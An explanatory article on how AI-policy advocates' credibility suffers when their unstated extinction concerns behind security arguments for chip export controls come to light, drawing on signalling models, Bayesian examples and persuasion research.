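# What happens to advocates' credibility when an undisclosed motive comes to light: security arguments and extinction concerns in AI policy

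## Security arguments made by people worried about extinction

Some people who try to influence AI policy believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, but they do not always say so when they argue for a law. Some instead make a security argument, one based on national security goals such as keeping advanced chips from a rival's military or weapons know-how from terrorists. The extinction concern is then an ulterior motive, an unstated reason for their advocacy that differs from the one they give. How the public and policymakers react when they learn of it, and whether they listen less to later warnings about AI, is a question about persuasion and trust, separate from whether the practice is ethical or lawful.

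A hypothetical policy analyst at a small Washington think tank mainly fears loss of control, meaning that companies will build AI systems people can no longer correct or switch off. In November 2026 she asks the staff of a House committee to support the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make companies track the location of advanced AI chips to stop smugglers from getting them into China. She talks about China's military for half an hour and never mentions loss of control. Six months later a newspaper prints an internal memo in which she wrote that the bill matters because governments will need to know where the chips are when they decide to halt AI development.

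The analyst is invented, but lawmakers really were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports that month, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), and congressional Republicans wanted to attach new restrictions to the annual defence bill. She gave the familiar reason for such controls. Washington has tried for years to limit China's access to chips from Nvidia, the leading designer, because it does not want the Chinese military to benefit from them.

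### Two fears, one bill

Training advanced AI takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on preventing the worst outcomes, explains that this gives governments a means of control because large stocks of chips are detectable and chips are easy to count. A government that knows where the chips are and how they are being used can check that nobody is running a dangerous project. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a "pause button" on AI, includes export controls among its tools because they take effect at the border, before anyone has accumulated a dangerous amount of computing power.

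A person who has never thought about extinction can want the same export controls. In June 2026 a coalition of national-security advocates wrote to Congress asking for tighter controls, and FDD Action (2026), one of the groups behind the letter, warned that smuggling and rented cloud access would give Beijing the means to challenge the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) combines the security and extinction arguments. It proposes treating AI chips like enriched uranium to keep them from rogue actors, and argues that export controls helped make catastrophes involving weapons of mass destruction rare and could do the same for AI catastrophes.

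Extinction concerns also connect to chip controls in a less obvious way. Many people who worry about extinction also worry about an AI race, and chip controls look like a move in one. When Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, raised this with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He argued that if the United States and China are about even, both have reason to keep advancing and nothing holds either back. On that reasoning, a clear lead would give one side room to slow down.

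Security and extinction concerns support the same policies only up to a point, though, and where they diverge affects how a listener takes the news of a hidden motive. Beall (2025), a witness before the House committee on competition with China, described two races. One is the familiar contest for commercial and military advantage, which Beall thinks America can win. The other is a race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which he told the committee "cannot be won – only survived" and which may call for a treaty with Beijing. Tracking chips would help with both races. A treaty would mainly help with surviving the second, as would the global oversight council, perhaps under the United Nations, that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would put in charge of export rules. Few China hawks seem likely to support such a council. So when the committee staff read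 the analyst's memo, they learn something about her candour and also what she is likely to ask for next.

### Why lead with security

The simplest reason people worried about extinction make security arguments is that these arguments are sound on their own terms and listeners already care about security. An advocate with thirty minutes and a sceptical audience may see no point in adding a stranger argument about extinction when the security argument already supports the bill.

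Advocates also have tactical reasons for their choice of arguments and policies. The policy analyst Anton Leicht writes in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that in 2023, advocates of AI safety (the effort to prevent AI from causing accidents and escaping control) made a case about national security to conservatives and a case about big technology companies to liberals. Amodei says that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, pushed for export controls and transparency laws because little else seemed possible at the time. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on a forum for effective altruists, recommends opening with concrete, nearby harms when addressing the general public, because extinction moved people to act less than any other AI harm in a British trial.

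Others who fear extinction think it is a mistake to make security arguments instead. Nate Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that people are good at spotting game-playing, and that arguments tend to sound slightly "off" when the speaker is privately more worried about something else. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that the race to superintelligence should be stopped. His favourite example is a dinner where guests who worried about AI felt able to say only that it might help Iran with nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that he had a much bigger worry, which was that superintelligence would wipe everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

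Leicht makes a similar prediction from a different starting point. He expects that relabeling the old safety agenda as "security" won't fool anyone, because legislators' aides look up who the advocates are.

None of this measures how much credibility advocates lose when an undisclosed motive is exposed. Soares's evidence comes from dinners and book endorsements, and he is candid about its limits. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls arguing with a friend who had helped draft a failed California AI bill. The friend thought the bill had been too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid to make sense. He concedes that the bill's failure was consistent with both views.

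### Four kinds of silence

"Hiding a motive" covers several different acts, and an audience may well judge them differently.

The motive may be *public but not emphasised*. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is best known for a May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which hundreds of professors and the heads of major AI companies signed. Its advocacy affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, endorsed the Chip Security Act on the grounds that smugglers had diverted an estimated 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, and that such chips were powering missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. On a companion page, the Action Fund also cites American chips recovered from Russian military equipment in Ukraine and the size of America's lead over China in computing power. None of these arguments depends on extinction risk. But anyone who searches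 for the group's name will easily find the 2023 statement, and there is no sign that the group doubts its own security case.

The motive may go *unmentioned*, with no public record of it. This is true of the analyst until the memo appears. She has said nothing false, and she does think China's military is a problem, though a smaller one than the risk of extinction.

The motive may be *denied when asked*. Suppose an aide had asked the advocate, half joking, "This isn't about robots taking over, is it?" and she had answered no. The memo would then show that she had both withheld her motive and lied about it.

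Or the advocate may give *a reason she does not believe*. If she privately thought that the smuggled chips made no difference to China's army, her half-hour briefing would have misled the aides, and they would have reason to recheck every claim in it. Soares mostly complains about a milder case, in which people believe the tamer argument but think it beside the point.

The same conduct can look different to people who know different things. If the analyst keeps a blog about loss of control, a reporter who reads it will call her motive public, while an aide who has never heard of the blog may find the memo a revelation.

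All four cases differ from stating both concerns, as Beall did before the committee. Soares suggests wording for doing much the same in a private meeting. The advocate tells the senator what they believe, offers to explain whenever he is interested, and proposes working together in the meantime where their interests overlap.

### Motive, money and membership

An advocate's motive is her reason for wanting a policy. Her funding is the money she receives and who pays it, and her affiliations are the groups or movements she belongs to. Reporters and opponents can document a grant or a membership far more easily than a motive, so they often reveal a payment or a past job, and the audience infers the motive.

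In AI policy the affiliation at issue is usually effective altruism (EA), a movement that promotes using evidence and reason to do the most good. It took off in the 2010s with causes such as malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Its reputation suffered when its best-known donor, the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. Some of its members came to see AI as one of the gravest threats to future generations, and EA-linked donors have helped build and fund the AI safety field. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports total giving of over $1 billion in 2025, including $157 million for technical AI safety research, up from $46 million the year before. By September 2026 the movement was prominent enough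 for Trump administration officials to attack it by name.

Funding and membership are weak evidence of motive. Coefficient Giving also supported late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine and was the first major funder of the American campaign to build more housing, so a grant from it does not prove that the recipient fears extinction. A retired officer could take its money to study chip smuggling and be concerned only about the Chinese navy. Affiliation is also hard to establish. Scribner notes that *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, yet neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist.

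### What can fall, and with whom

A few terms recur in research on persuasion and in arguments about advocates. The examples continue with the analyst and one of the aides she met.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | How far an audience relies on a source, which depends on the expertise and trustworthiness it sees in her | The aide copies her smuggling figures into a briefing without checking them |
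| Exposure | The moment an audience learns of an undisclosed motive, from documents, reporting or the advocate's own words | The newspaper prints her memo |
| Accusation | An opponent's claim that a hidden motive exists, whether or not it does | A chip company calls the bill a doomsday cult's project |
| Discounting | Giving a message less weight because of its source, so that its effect shrinks towards zero | The aide drops her figures and drifts back to his earlier view of the bill |
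| Boomerang | A reaction that leaves opinion of a source or policy lower than before the message | The aide had no view of the bill before they met, and now he opposes it |
| Spillover | Loss of trust in people or arguments other than the ones exposed | The aide stops answering emails from every AI safety group |

Advocates can be accused of a hidden motive even when none has come to light, and even when they never had one. The news report *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes the company presenting chip limits proposed by Republicans as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers".

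Suppose the aide would have rated his support for the bill at 50 out of 100 before the meeting and 60 after it. If the memo then lowers his support to 55, or all the way back to 50, he has discounted what she told him. If his support falls to 40, that is a boomerang, and the bill would have been better off without the meeting.

Discovery of the motive could reduce support for the policy, trust in the advocate, and openness to later arguments. Support and trust may not fall together. The aide may keep backing the bill, because customs officials have told him the same things about smuggling, but never take another meeting with her. Openness to later arguments matters most to an advocate whose real worry is extinction, since she wanted more than chip tracking. If she comes back in 2028 to ask for a treaty on superintelligence, the office may not hear her out. It may also not hear out a colleague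 of hers who has talked about extinction openly from the start.

How much credibility advocates lose probably depends on who learns of the motive. Most members of the public never learn which expert persuaded which committee, and if they saw the story at all, it would be as a headline about a group they had not heard of. Legislators and their staff deal with the same advocates year after year, and Leicht expects them to ask for a rundown on anyone who comes to brief them. Officials, such as those at the Commerce Department who administer export controls, have their own information and rely less on any one visitor. Coalition partners have signed the same letters as the advocates. *The Philadelphia Inquirer*'s *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an example from outside the security field, in which labour unions and a conservative think tank signed a joint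 declaration on AI policy alongside AI safety groups, though these new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Such partners may object more to hearing about the fear from a reporter than to the fear itself.

Researchers could easily design a direct test of how disclosure affects credibility. They would give legislative aides a security argument for a chip bill and tell a random half that its author's main concern is extinction. They would then compare the two groups' views of the bill and the author, and their responses to a second message some weeks later. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The available evidence is mostly indirect, drawn from experiments on other kinds of hidden motive and from histories of movements whose undisclosed backers or aims came to light. The experiments usually recruit members of the public rather than aides or officials.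 AI policy has had its own accusations and real disclosures since 2023, but they often arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

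## Theory: what a listener should conclude from a hidden motive

Economists and political scientists have built models of a speaker who knows more than a listener and has different goals. The listener in these models is idealised and draws every inference the facts allow and no others. His reaction is a useful baseline for the aide who reads the analyst's memo, because it shows how far the evidence alone should change the aide's beliefs.

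### Different aims, vaguer messages

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check. It shows that when the speaker's and listener's aims differ, the speaker will in effect reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the listener learns more when their aims are closer.

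An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the seriousness of chip smuggling runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the aide wants a bill exactly as strict as the problem is serious. The analyst wants it 10 points stricter. If he believed exact figures, she would add 10 to each, so he can't trust them. She can still credibly tell him "minor" (below 30) or "serious" (above 30), and he then chooses the midpoint of that range, a strictness of 15 or 65. When the true level is exactly 30, she wants 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 she prefers 15 and above 30 she prefers 65, so she has no reason to mislead him about which range the level is in. If their aims were 5 points apart, she could credibly use three categories. If they were 25 or more apart, he could learn nothing from what she said.

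The aide can trust the analyst if they would want the same thing done given the facts, even if their reasons differ completely. If her fear of extinction led her to want the same bill he would want, he could safely believe her. But the reason in her memo would hold even if smuggling were trivial.

Unlike the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model, the aide doesn't know how large the gap is until he reads the memo. His ignorance doesn't necessarily hurt him. In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarasz (2008) compared experts who must disclose a bias with experts who need not. They found that in many scenarios both the expert and the listener do better without disclosure, partly because a strongly biased expert can communicate more precisely when her bias is hidden.

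### How far one memo should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can be used to roughly estimate the size of the effect. The numbers are again invented. Before anyone speaks to him, the aide gives a 50% chance to the security claim that smuggled chips are strengthening China's military. A *candid* advocate, who sometimes makes mistakes, asserts the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. A *committed* advocate, who wants the policy whether or not the claim is true, asserts it with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false.

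Because the aide starts at 50%, his new belief is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. That gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, for the candid advocate and 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or 54%, for the committed one. Usually he can't tell which type he has met. If he thinks 20% of advocates are committed, he averages each probability across the two types in that proportion, and his new belief is 74%.

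| Who the aide thinks is speaking | Chance she asserts the claim if true | Chance she asserts it if false | His belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candid advocate | 0.90 | 0.20 | 82% |
| A committed advocate | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Unidentified, 20% committed | 0.91 | 0.32 | 74% |
| Unidentified, 50% committed | 0.925 | 0.50 | 65% |

When the memo shows that the analyst is committed, the aide's belief drops from 74% to 54%, close to the 50% he started with. In the terms used earlier, he has discounted her claim. Exposure alone can't lower his belief below 50%, which is where it would return if she would have made the claim regardless of the facts.

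*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) derives a formula with the same property. A decision maker hears from an adviser who is either "good" and shares his aims, or "bad" and always pushes for the same decision. After she recommends that decision, the probability he assigns to the facts supporting it is (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ), where λ is the chance that she is good and γ is the chance that a good adviser's information is right. As λ falls to zero, this probability approaches one half, the same as before she spoke.

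The result is sensitive to the 0.8. The memo shows why the analyst wants the bill, but the aide has to guess how that affects her treatment of facts. If he thinks a committed advocate would assert a false claim only half the time, his belief ends up at 66%. If he has checked her figures for years and thinks she is as careful as anyone, it rises to 82%, higher than before he saw the memo.

The same calculation applies to an advocate who states her extinction concern at the outset. If the aide assumes that people with her concern stretch security claims, his confidence is 54% from the start, whereas silence would have kept it at 74% until somebody found the memo. In the model, she therefore does better within a single meeting by keeping quiet. Openness can still help her if it persuades him that she is equally frank about facts, or if exposure is likely and would spoil later meetings.

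### The next advocate through the door

Suppose the memo leads the aide to think that 50% of advocates are committed, up from 20%. The next advocate whose motive he doesn't know will bring him only to 65%, even if she is a retired officer who has never thought about extinction. The same words would have brought him to 74% before the memo. This spillover is rational, because the aide can't see motives and so judges each stranger by what he has learned about the group.

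A jump from 20% to 50% is large for one case, though. An aide who had dealt with 20 such advocates and counted four as committed would now count five in 21, and the next speaker would bring him to 73%. Spillover should be worst when listeners have met few advocates, or when the exposed document shows a plan that many advocates shared.

A speaker can also earn trust through repeated dealings. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge her only by her record. She becomes credible by being repeatedly accurate and useful, and at some point she may gain by using that credibility to mislead him. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual sequence in such models as early trust-building followed by exploitation, after which the trust is gone. The analyst's five good years therefore don't prove her good faith to the aide, because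 someone planning to mislead him later would have been accurate too. But the speakers who exploit trust in Sobel's model have interests opposed to the listener's. The analyst and the aide both want the chips tracked, and although the memo reveals a reason she hadn't stated, it doesn't show that anything she told him was false.

Morris adds that honest people can suffer too. Committed advocates assert the security claim more often than candid ones, so asserting it makes a speaker look more likely to be committed. With the invented numbers, the aide's estimate that the speaker is committed rises from 20% to 28% when she makes the claim, before any memo appears. A retired officer who wants a hearing on other subjects may therefore drop a true argument about chips to avoid being taken for someone secretly motivated by fear of extinction. Morris shows that if advisers care enough about their reputations,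 they convey no information. Chung and Harbaugh (2017), in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, found part of this pattern in an experiment. Listeners partly discounted a biased expert's recommendation but still found it somewhat persuasive. When listeners were unsure whether an expert was biased, biased experts lied more and unbiased ones adjusted their advice to avoid seeming biased.

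Distrust can also be self-confirming, as in the model in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025). Two sides try to avoid a conflict, and their private messages sometimes leak along with what happened next. Once a failed overture is public, later listeners expect the worst. Something similar could happen on Capitol Hill if offices stopped meeting AI safety groups, because the groups would then have no chance to build a better record.

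Knowing about a speaker's bias can also lead listeners to judge the speaker less harshly. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) models a panel of experts who care about their reputation for ability. When an auditor publishes each expert's conflict of interest by name, the audience gives less weight to a report that fits the conflict, but also excuses the expert because it expected that report from her. This weakens the experts' incentive to report evidence against their own side. In large panels where nearly everyone follows their bias, that incentive is four times as strong if the auditor publishes nothing as it is if the auditor publishes names, and five times as strong if the auditor publishes only how many experts lean each way. A coalition could apply this by stating how many of its signatories mainly fear extinction without saying which ones. This would work only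 if outsiders could not already infer who they are from public affiliations.

### What silence gives away

The aide might have drawn conclusions even before the memo, from what the analyst left out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who may withhold facts about his product but cannot misstate them, and a buyer who can tell when he is withholding something. The buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman's 1981 paper on warranties reached the same result by essentially the same argument. Sellers with the best goods gain by proving it. Buyers then think less of everyone who stays quiet, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst sellers have no reason to.

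This logic applies poorly to motives. An advocate can't prove that she cares only about the Chinese navy the way a salesman can demonstrate a product, and anyone can claim to have that motive. Visitors to a congressional office don't normally list all their reasons, so an aide who hears nothing about extinction has little cause to think that someone is hiding it. A speaker may also keep quiet because she can't predict how the listener will take the news, a situation that *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) examines. An analyst who doesn't know whether a senator finds extinction talk visionary or cranky may skip it in both cases, so the senator can infer little about her beliefs from her silence.

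The aide learns more from an advocate's silence when he had reason to expect an answer, as when he asks whether she worries about superintelligence and she changes the subject. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, shows that a listener should become more sceptical of an incomplete account when he expects the speaker to have more evidence. A think tank with ten researchers on chip smuggling should therefore get less benefit of the doubt about a missing figure than a lone volunteer.

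Suspicion about missing evidence can also produce a boomerang, which exposing the motive alone could not. Suppose any given advocate has an even chance of having seen an unpublished customs audit that settles whether the security claim is true. The analyst never mentioned an audit. A candid advocate would have shown the aide any audit she had seen, so her silence would mean she had seen none, and his belief would stay at 82%. A committed advocate would show the audit only if it helped her, so she would stay silent half the time if the claim is true and always if it is false. Her silence therefore halves the odds in favour of the claim, and the aide's belief falls to 37%, well below the 50% he started with.

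Real listeners seem to infer too little from silence. In the laboratory game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, people disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not, contrary to Milgrom's prediction of full disclosure. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, note that listeners in such experiments stay too optimistic about what they have not been told. An omission may therefore do little harm to an advocate's credibility at the time and much more later, when a newspaper story prompts listeners to wonder what else she left out.

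### Evidence the aide can check

The analyst would lose much less if her case rested on facts the aide could verify. In *The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia and McCubbins (1998) ask how citizens can learn from speakers they have no personal reason to trust. In their model, a speaker who may be lying tells a voter that one option is better or worse than another. According to Lupia's (2004) summary, a voter with nothing else to go on is persuaded only if he believes that the speaker knows the subject and shares his interests. But three outside forces in the model can substitute for shared interests: a chance that someone will verify the statement, a penalty for lying, and costly effort by the speaker that the listener can observe. Jurors, for example, can believe witnesses they have never met because lawyers cross-examine witnesses and perjury is a crime.

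The memo weakens the aide's belief that he and the analyst want the same things. It doesn't change his view of her expertise, and he can still call the customs service to check her security claim. She would also face penalties for lying if she testified before a committee, which she doesn't face when talking in his office. Working hard for the bill does less for her credibility, because someone who fears extinction would work just as hard whether or not the security claim was true.

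Suppose she had pointed the aide to a customs record of a large seizure, and that such a record would exist with probability 0.6 if the security claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Once he has confirmed the record himself, it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by six, no matter who told him about it. He would then give the claim a 96% chance of being true after hearing a candid advocate and 88% after hearing a committed one. The record would narrow the gap between the two from 28 percentage points to about 8.

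Checkable evidence can still mislead, because the speaker chooses it. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time for only a few facts. The salesman picks the most flattering ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest he has seen. That correction is harder for a listener who doesn't know which way the speaker leans. Mezzetti (2025), in *Manipulative Disclosure*, shows that an expert with a bias of unknown direction can steer a decision maker using only verifiable data. From the memo, the aide now knows which way the analyst probably slanted her selection, and he can ask customs about the cases she didn't bring him.

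### Where real audiences differ

People in congressional offices don't multiply odds. An aide with forty meetings a week may never hear about the memo, or may see only a headline and dismiss everyone with a similar affiliation, which is a much cruder update than going from four in 20 to five in 21. Party loyalty matters too. An aide whose boss has already promised to vote for the bill has a strong incentive to call the memo a distraction, while an aide to an opponent has a strong incentive to circulate it.

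The models also leave out resentment. In them, the listener cares about a hidden motive only for what it implies about the truth of the claim, so he would keep using the analyst's figures once he had checked them. But many people think it is wrong to deceive them, even with accurate information, and an aide who feels that way may stop taking the analyst's calls even though all her figures were right.

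## Experiments on suspicion and persuasion knowledge

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied for decades how people react when they suspect a speaker of an unstated motive. The listeners in these studies are typically students or shoppers hearing from someone with something to sell. On average, learning of the motive lowers the speaker's credibility only a little. The drop seems to be much larger when listeners learn of the motive after the message, as the aide does.

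### What the listener already knows

Most of this research starts from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), in which Friestad and Wright objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders. In their model, listeners draw on what they know about the topic and the speaker, and on their persuasion knowledge, which is what they believe about persuaders' motives and tactics in general. They build this up over a lifetime of advertisements, sales pitches and requests for favours.

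The aide knows a fair amount about export controls. He knows that the analyst works for a small think tank and that her figures have been right for years. He also knows that visitors to the office tend to open with whatever his boss cares about. The memo adds to what he knows about her and leads him to see her half-hour on China's military as a tactic.

Friestad and Wright call what happens next a change of meaning. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) describes it for articles and videos that a company has paid for. The content seems genuine and entertaining until the reader realises that its purpose is to sell. It then means something else to him, and he may feel deceived. Similarly, the aide comes to see a briefing about China as one that used China to get his vote. None of the analyst's facts have changed, but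 he may now think less of both her and her case.

Recognising a tactic doesn't have to hurt the speaker, though, because the listener's opinion of the tactic matters more than whether he notices it. Isaac and Grayson, in *Beyond Skepticism* (2017), found in four studies that people who drew on their persuasion knowledge sometimes rated a persuader as more credible, because they considered the tactic a credible way to persuade. An aide who thinks about how the analyst argues might give her credit for citing a customs record he can check. He might also see starting with the listener's concerns as normal manners on Capitol Hill.

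People have to notice an ulterior motive before they can react to it. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied when people suspect that a salesperson's flattery is meant to make a sale. They compared customers, who are busy keeping up their side of the conversation, with onlookers, who have attention to spare. Both groups took the sales motive into account when it came readily to mind. When it was less obvious, customers were less likely than onlookers to think of it and judged the salesperson more sincere.

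In the meeting, the aide is in the customer's position. He has to follow an argument about chip smuggling and think of questions, and nothing about a chip-tracking bill suggests a plan to halt AI development. A reporter reading the memo at her desk is in the onlooker's position. Once her story appears, the motive comes to the aide's mind easily, even on a busy day, and may do so whenever anyone else brings up chips. Suspicion would then spread to other advocates without the aide estimating how many of them are hiding something. A vivid accusation could have the same effect even without a memo to support it.

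Suspicion also makes people think harder about a speaker. People normally assume that someone who argues for a position believes in it, even when circumstances would explain the argument just as well. In *Effects of Suspicion on Attributional Thinking and the Correspondence Bias* (1996), the psychologist Steven Fein found that people who suspected an ulterior motive were less likely to make this assumption and thought more carefully about the person's reasons for acting. A suspicious aide may therefore stop assuming that the analyst cares about China at all, even though she does.

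### Biased or dishonest

An experiment that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken published in 1978 is closer to the analyst's case than most, because the speaker was a politician with a cause. As Wood (1978) describes it in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, subjects read about a small town in the American West whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. A rapid overhaul might put the company in financial trouble, while gradual changes might permanently pollute the river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

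Some subjects learned that the lawyer had past ties to either environmental groups or industry. Those who learned of environmental ties thought his background helped explain his position. They judged him sincere but thought his commitments had distorted his view of the facts, and they were less persuaded than subjects who heard the same case but learned that he had industry ties. Wood calls this an expectation of *knowledge bias*.

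Other subjects learned that he was addressing either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism. When he praised the river to people who already wanted to save it, subjects suspected *reporting bias*, meaning that he was unwilling to say what he really thought. They judged him insincere, and again he was less persuasive.

The memo exposes the analyst to suspicion of both knowledge bias and reporting bias. The first suspicion arises because she wants the chips tracked whatever the Chinese army does with them, so she may be too quick to believe bad news about smuggling. The second arises because she talked about China to people who worry about China and saved her larger worry for a memo to colleagues. She sincerely believes both arguments, which ought to protect her from a charge of dishonesty but may not. In the mayoral experiment, people inferred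 insincerity merely from how well a speech suited its audience, and the aide also has written evidence that the analyst left something out.

His response should depend on which fault he sees. If he thinks she is biased, he can adjust her smuggling estimates downwards and still trust her on matters that don't affect the bill, such as how customs officers record a seizure. If he thinks she is dishonest, he can't tell which of her statements need correcting or in which direction.

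Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty found in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* (2020) that people treat bias and untrustworthiness as separate faults, and that a speaker who seems biased loses credibility even if people think she is honest. In related work published that year, they found that a change of position is more surprising from a biased speaker than from an untrustworthy one, because people expect a biased speaker to keep taking the same side but don't expect an untrustworthy speaker to be consistent. This surprise can make the new position more persuasive.

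This gives an honest but biased advocate a way to recover some influence. Suppose the analyst tells the aide that smuggling has fallen and that one section of the bill is no longer worth its cost. Everyone now knows she wants chips tracked, so he has good reason to believe her. If he had concluded that she was a liar, he might suspect another hidden motive.

The mayoral experiment can make exposure seem more damaging than it is, because it compared a speaker whose background explained his position with one whose background made it surprising. The aide had no particular expectations about the analyst before the memo. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano that is closer to the aide's situation. In it, a speaker who took the position people expected of him was slightly less credible than one they had no expectations about, but equally persuasive.

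Wood also predicted that a good record would help less when a speaker asks for something extreme, because listeners who find a position unacceptable won't believe that the facts led anyone to it and will attribute it to bias, whatever the speaker's background. Many aides might react this way to a treaty halting work on superintelligence, and would then see an advocate who asked for one as biased even if she had never hidden anything.

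### How much credibility people take away

Eisend and Tarrahi's *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021) reviewed more than 25 years of research on the persuasion knowledge model. Most studies found that people who use their persuasion knowledge do more to cope with a persuasion attempt and judge the marketer's actions less favourably, but the findings varied considerably.

The 2020 meta-analysis by Eisend and colleagues estimated the effect of one way of revealing a motive, a notice that content is sponsored, such as "#spon" on a social media post. It combined the results of 61 papers, with 57 separate data sets and about 279,000 respondents. Each study compared people who saw such a notice with people who saw the same content without one. The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and zero means that the notice made no difference.

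| Outcome | Average effect of the notice |
|---|---|
| Understanding that the content is meant to persuade | +0.26 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or feeling deceived | +0.11 |
| Credibility of the source or message | −0.13 |
| Opinion of the sponsored brand | −0.11 |
| Opinion of the blogger, game or other source | −0.05 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise act | −0.02 |

The last two effects are too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Even the effect on credibility is modest. If half the people in a study saw the notice, a correlation of −0.13 means the average person who saw it gave a lower credibility rating than about 60% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the notice had no effect.

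Notices lowered credibility much more when they came after the content (an average effect of −0.42) than when they came earlier (−0.01). By the same calculation, the average person who saw a late notice rated credibility lower than about 82% of those who saw none. Late notices also lowered opinion of the brand more than earlier ones did (−0.35 compared with −0.05).

These figures bear directly on whether to mention an extinction concern at the outset, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Only 15 of the 82 estimates for credibility came from late notices, and those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways. A late notice in an experiment also arrives minutes after the content, whereas the analyst's memo appears after six months. Still, a large effect is plausible, because a reader who knows from the first line that a company paid for an article can allow for that while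 reading, whereas one who finds out at the end has already believed the article and may feel foolish.

American audiences were also harsher. The average effect on credibility was −0.23 in samples from the United States and −0.03 elsewhere.

Eisend and colleagues also tried to work out which realisation lowers people's opinion of a brand. Recognising that something was an advertisement helped people remember the brand but had no clear effect on what they thought of it. Understanding that the advertisement was meant to influence them, which in some studies included suspecting an ulterior motive, was associated with a lower opinion. The aide always knew that the analyst was an advocate, so her credibility suffers little when he learns that she had been trying to persuade him, but it may suffer more when he learns what she wanted. The evidence is partly correlational, however, and people who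 dislike a message may be quicker to suspect the motives behind it.

Another limitation of all these comparisons is that both groups saw the message, so the results can show discounting but not a boomerang. In a 2026 conference paper on "washing", as when a company exaggerates its environmental record, Nielsen, Bellger and Siems write that a campaign starts to do harm once customers suspect it, but they apply Friestad and Wright's model to a new subject and don't test that claim. Studies that include a group who hear no message provide better evidence.

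### Whether the argument recovers

Many such studies come from research on the *sleeper effect*, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. During the Second World War, researchers found that an army propaganda film had changed American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. One explanation was that the soldiers were at first suspicious of the motives behind the film, but later forgot its source while still remembering its content. To test this, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people identical articles on subjects such as atomic submarines and antihistamines, and attributed them to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources.

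The trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first. Later their influence faded, while that of the untrustworthy sources held steady or grew slightly. Participants could still name the source when asked, so Hovland and Weiss concluded that people no longer connected it with the argument.

Kumkale and Albarracín, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), combined 72 data sets on the subject. Immediately after receiving a message, people who had been given a reason to distrust it still agreed with it more than people who had received no message, by 0.19 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary), with no sign that the message had backfired.

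Over the following weeks, agreement with the distrusted messages rose by 0.08 on average, no more than it rose among people who had received no message. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed mainly because agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21.

A true recovery did appear when people learned of the reason for distrust after the message and were able and motivated to think about the arguments. Their agreement rose by about 0.25, significantly more than among people who had received no message. The recovery was also larger when the reason for distrust had at first cancelled most of the message's effect, since there was then more agreement to regain.

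The aide fits these conditions quite well. He heard the security argument before he read the memo, he knows the subject, and his job gives him reason to think about it. If the memo cancels the 10 points of support gained from the analyst's briefing, some of those points may come back. However, the experiments were small, typically with 27 people per group, and mostly used students. The first follow-up came after an average of 18 days. Participants also probably had no newspaper cutting on file to remind them of the discrediting information.

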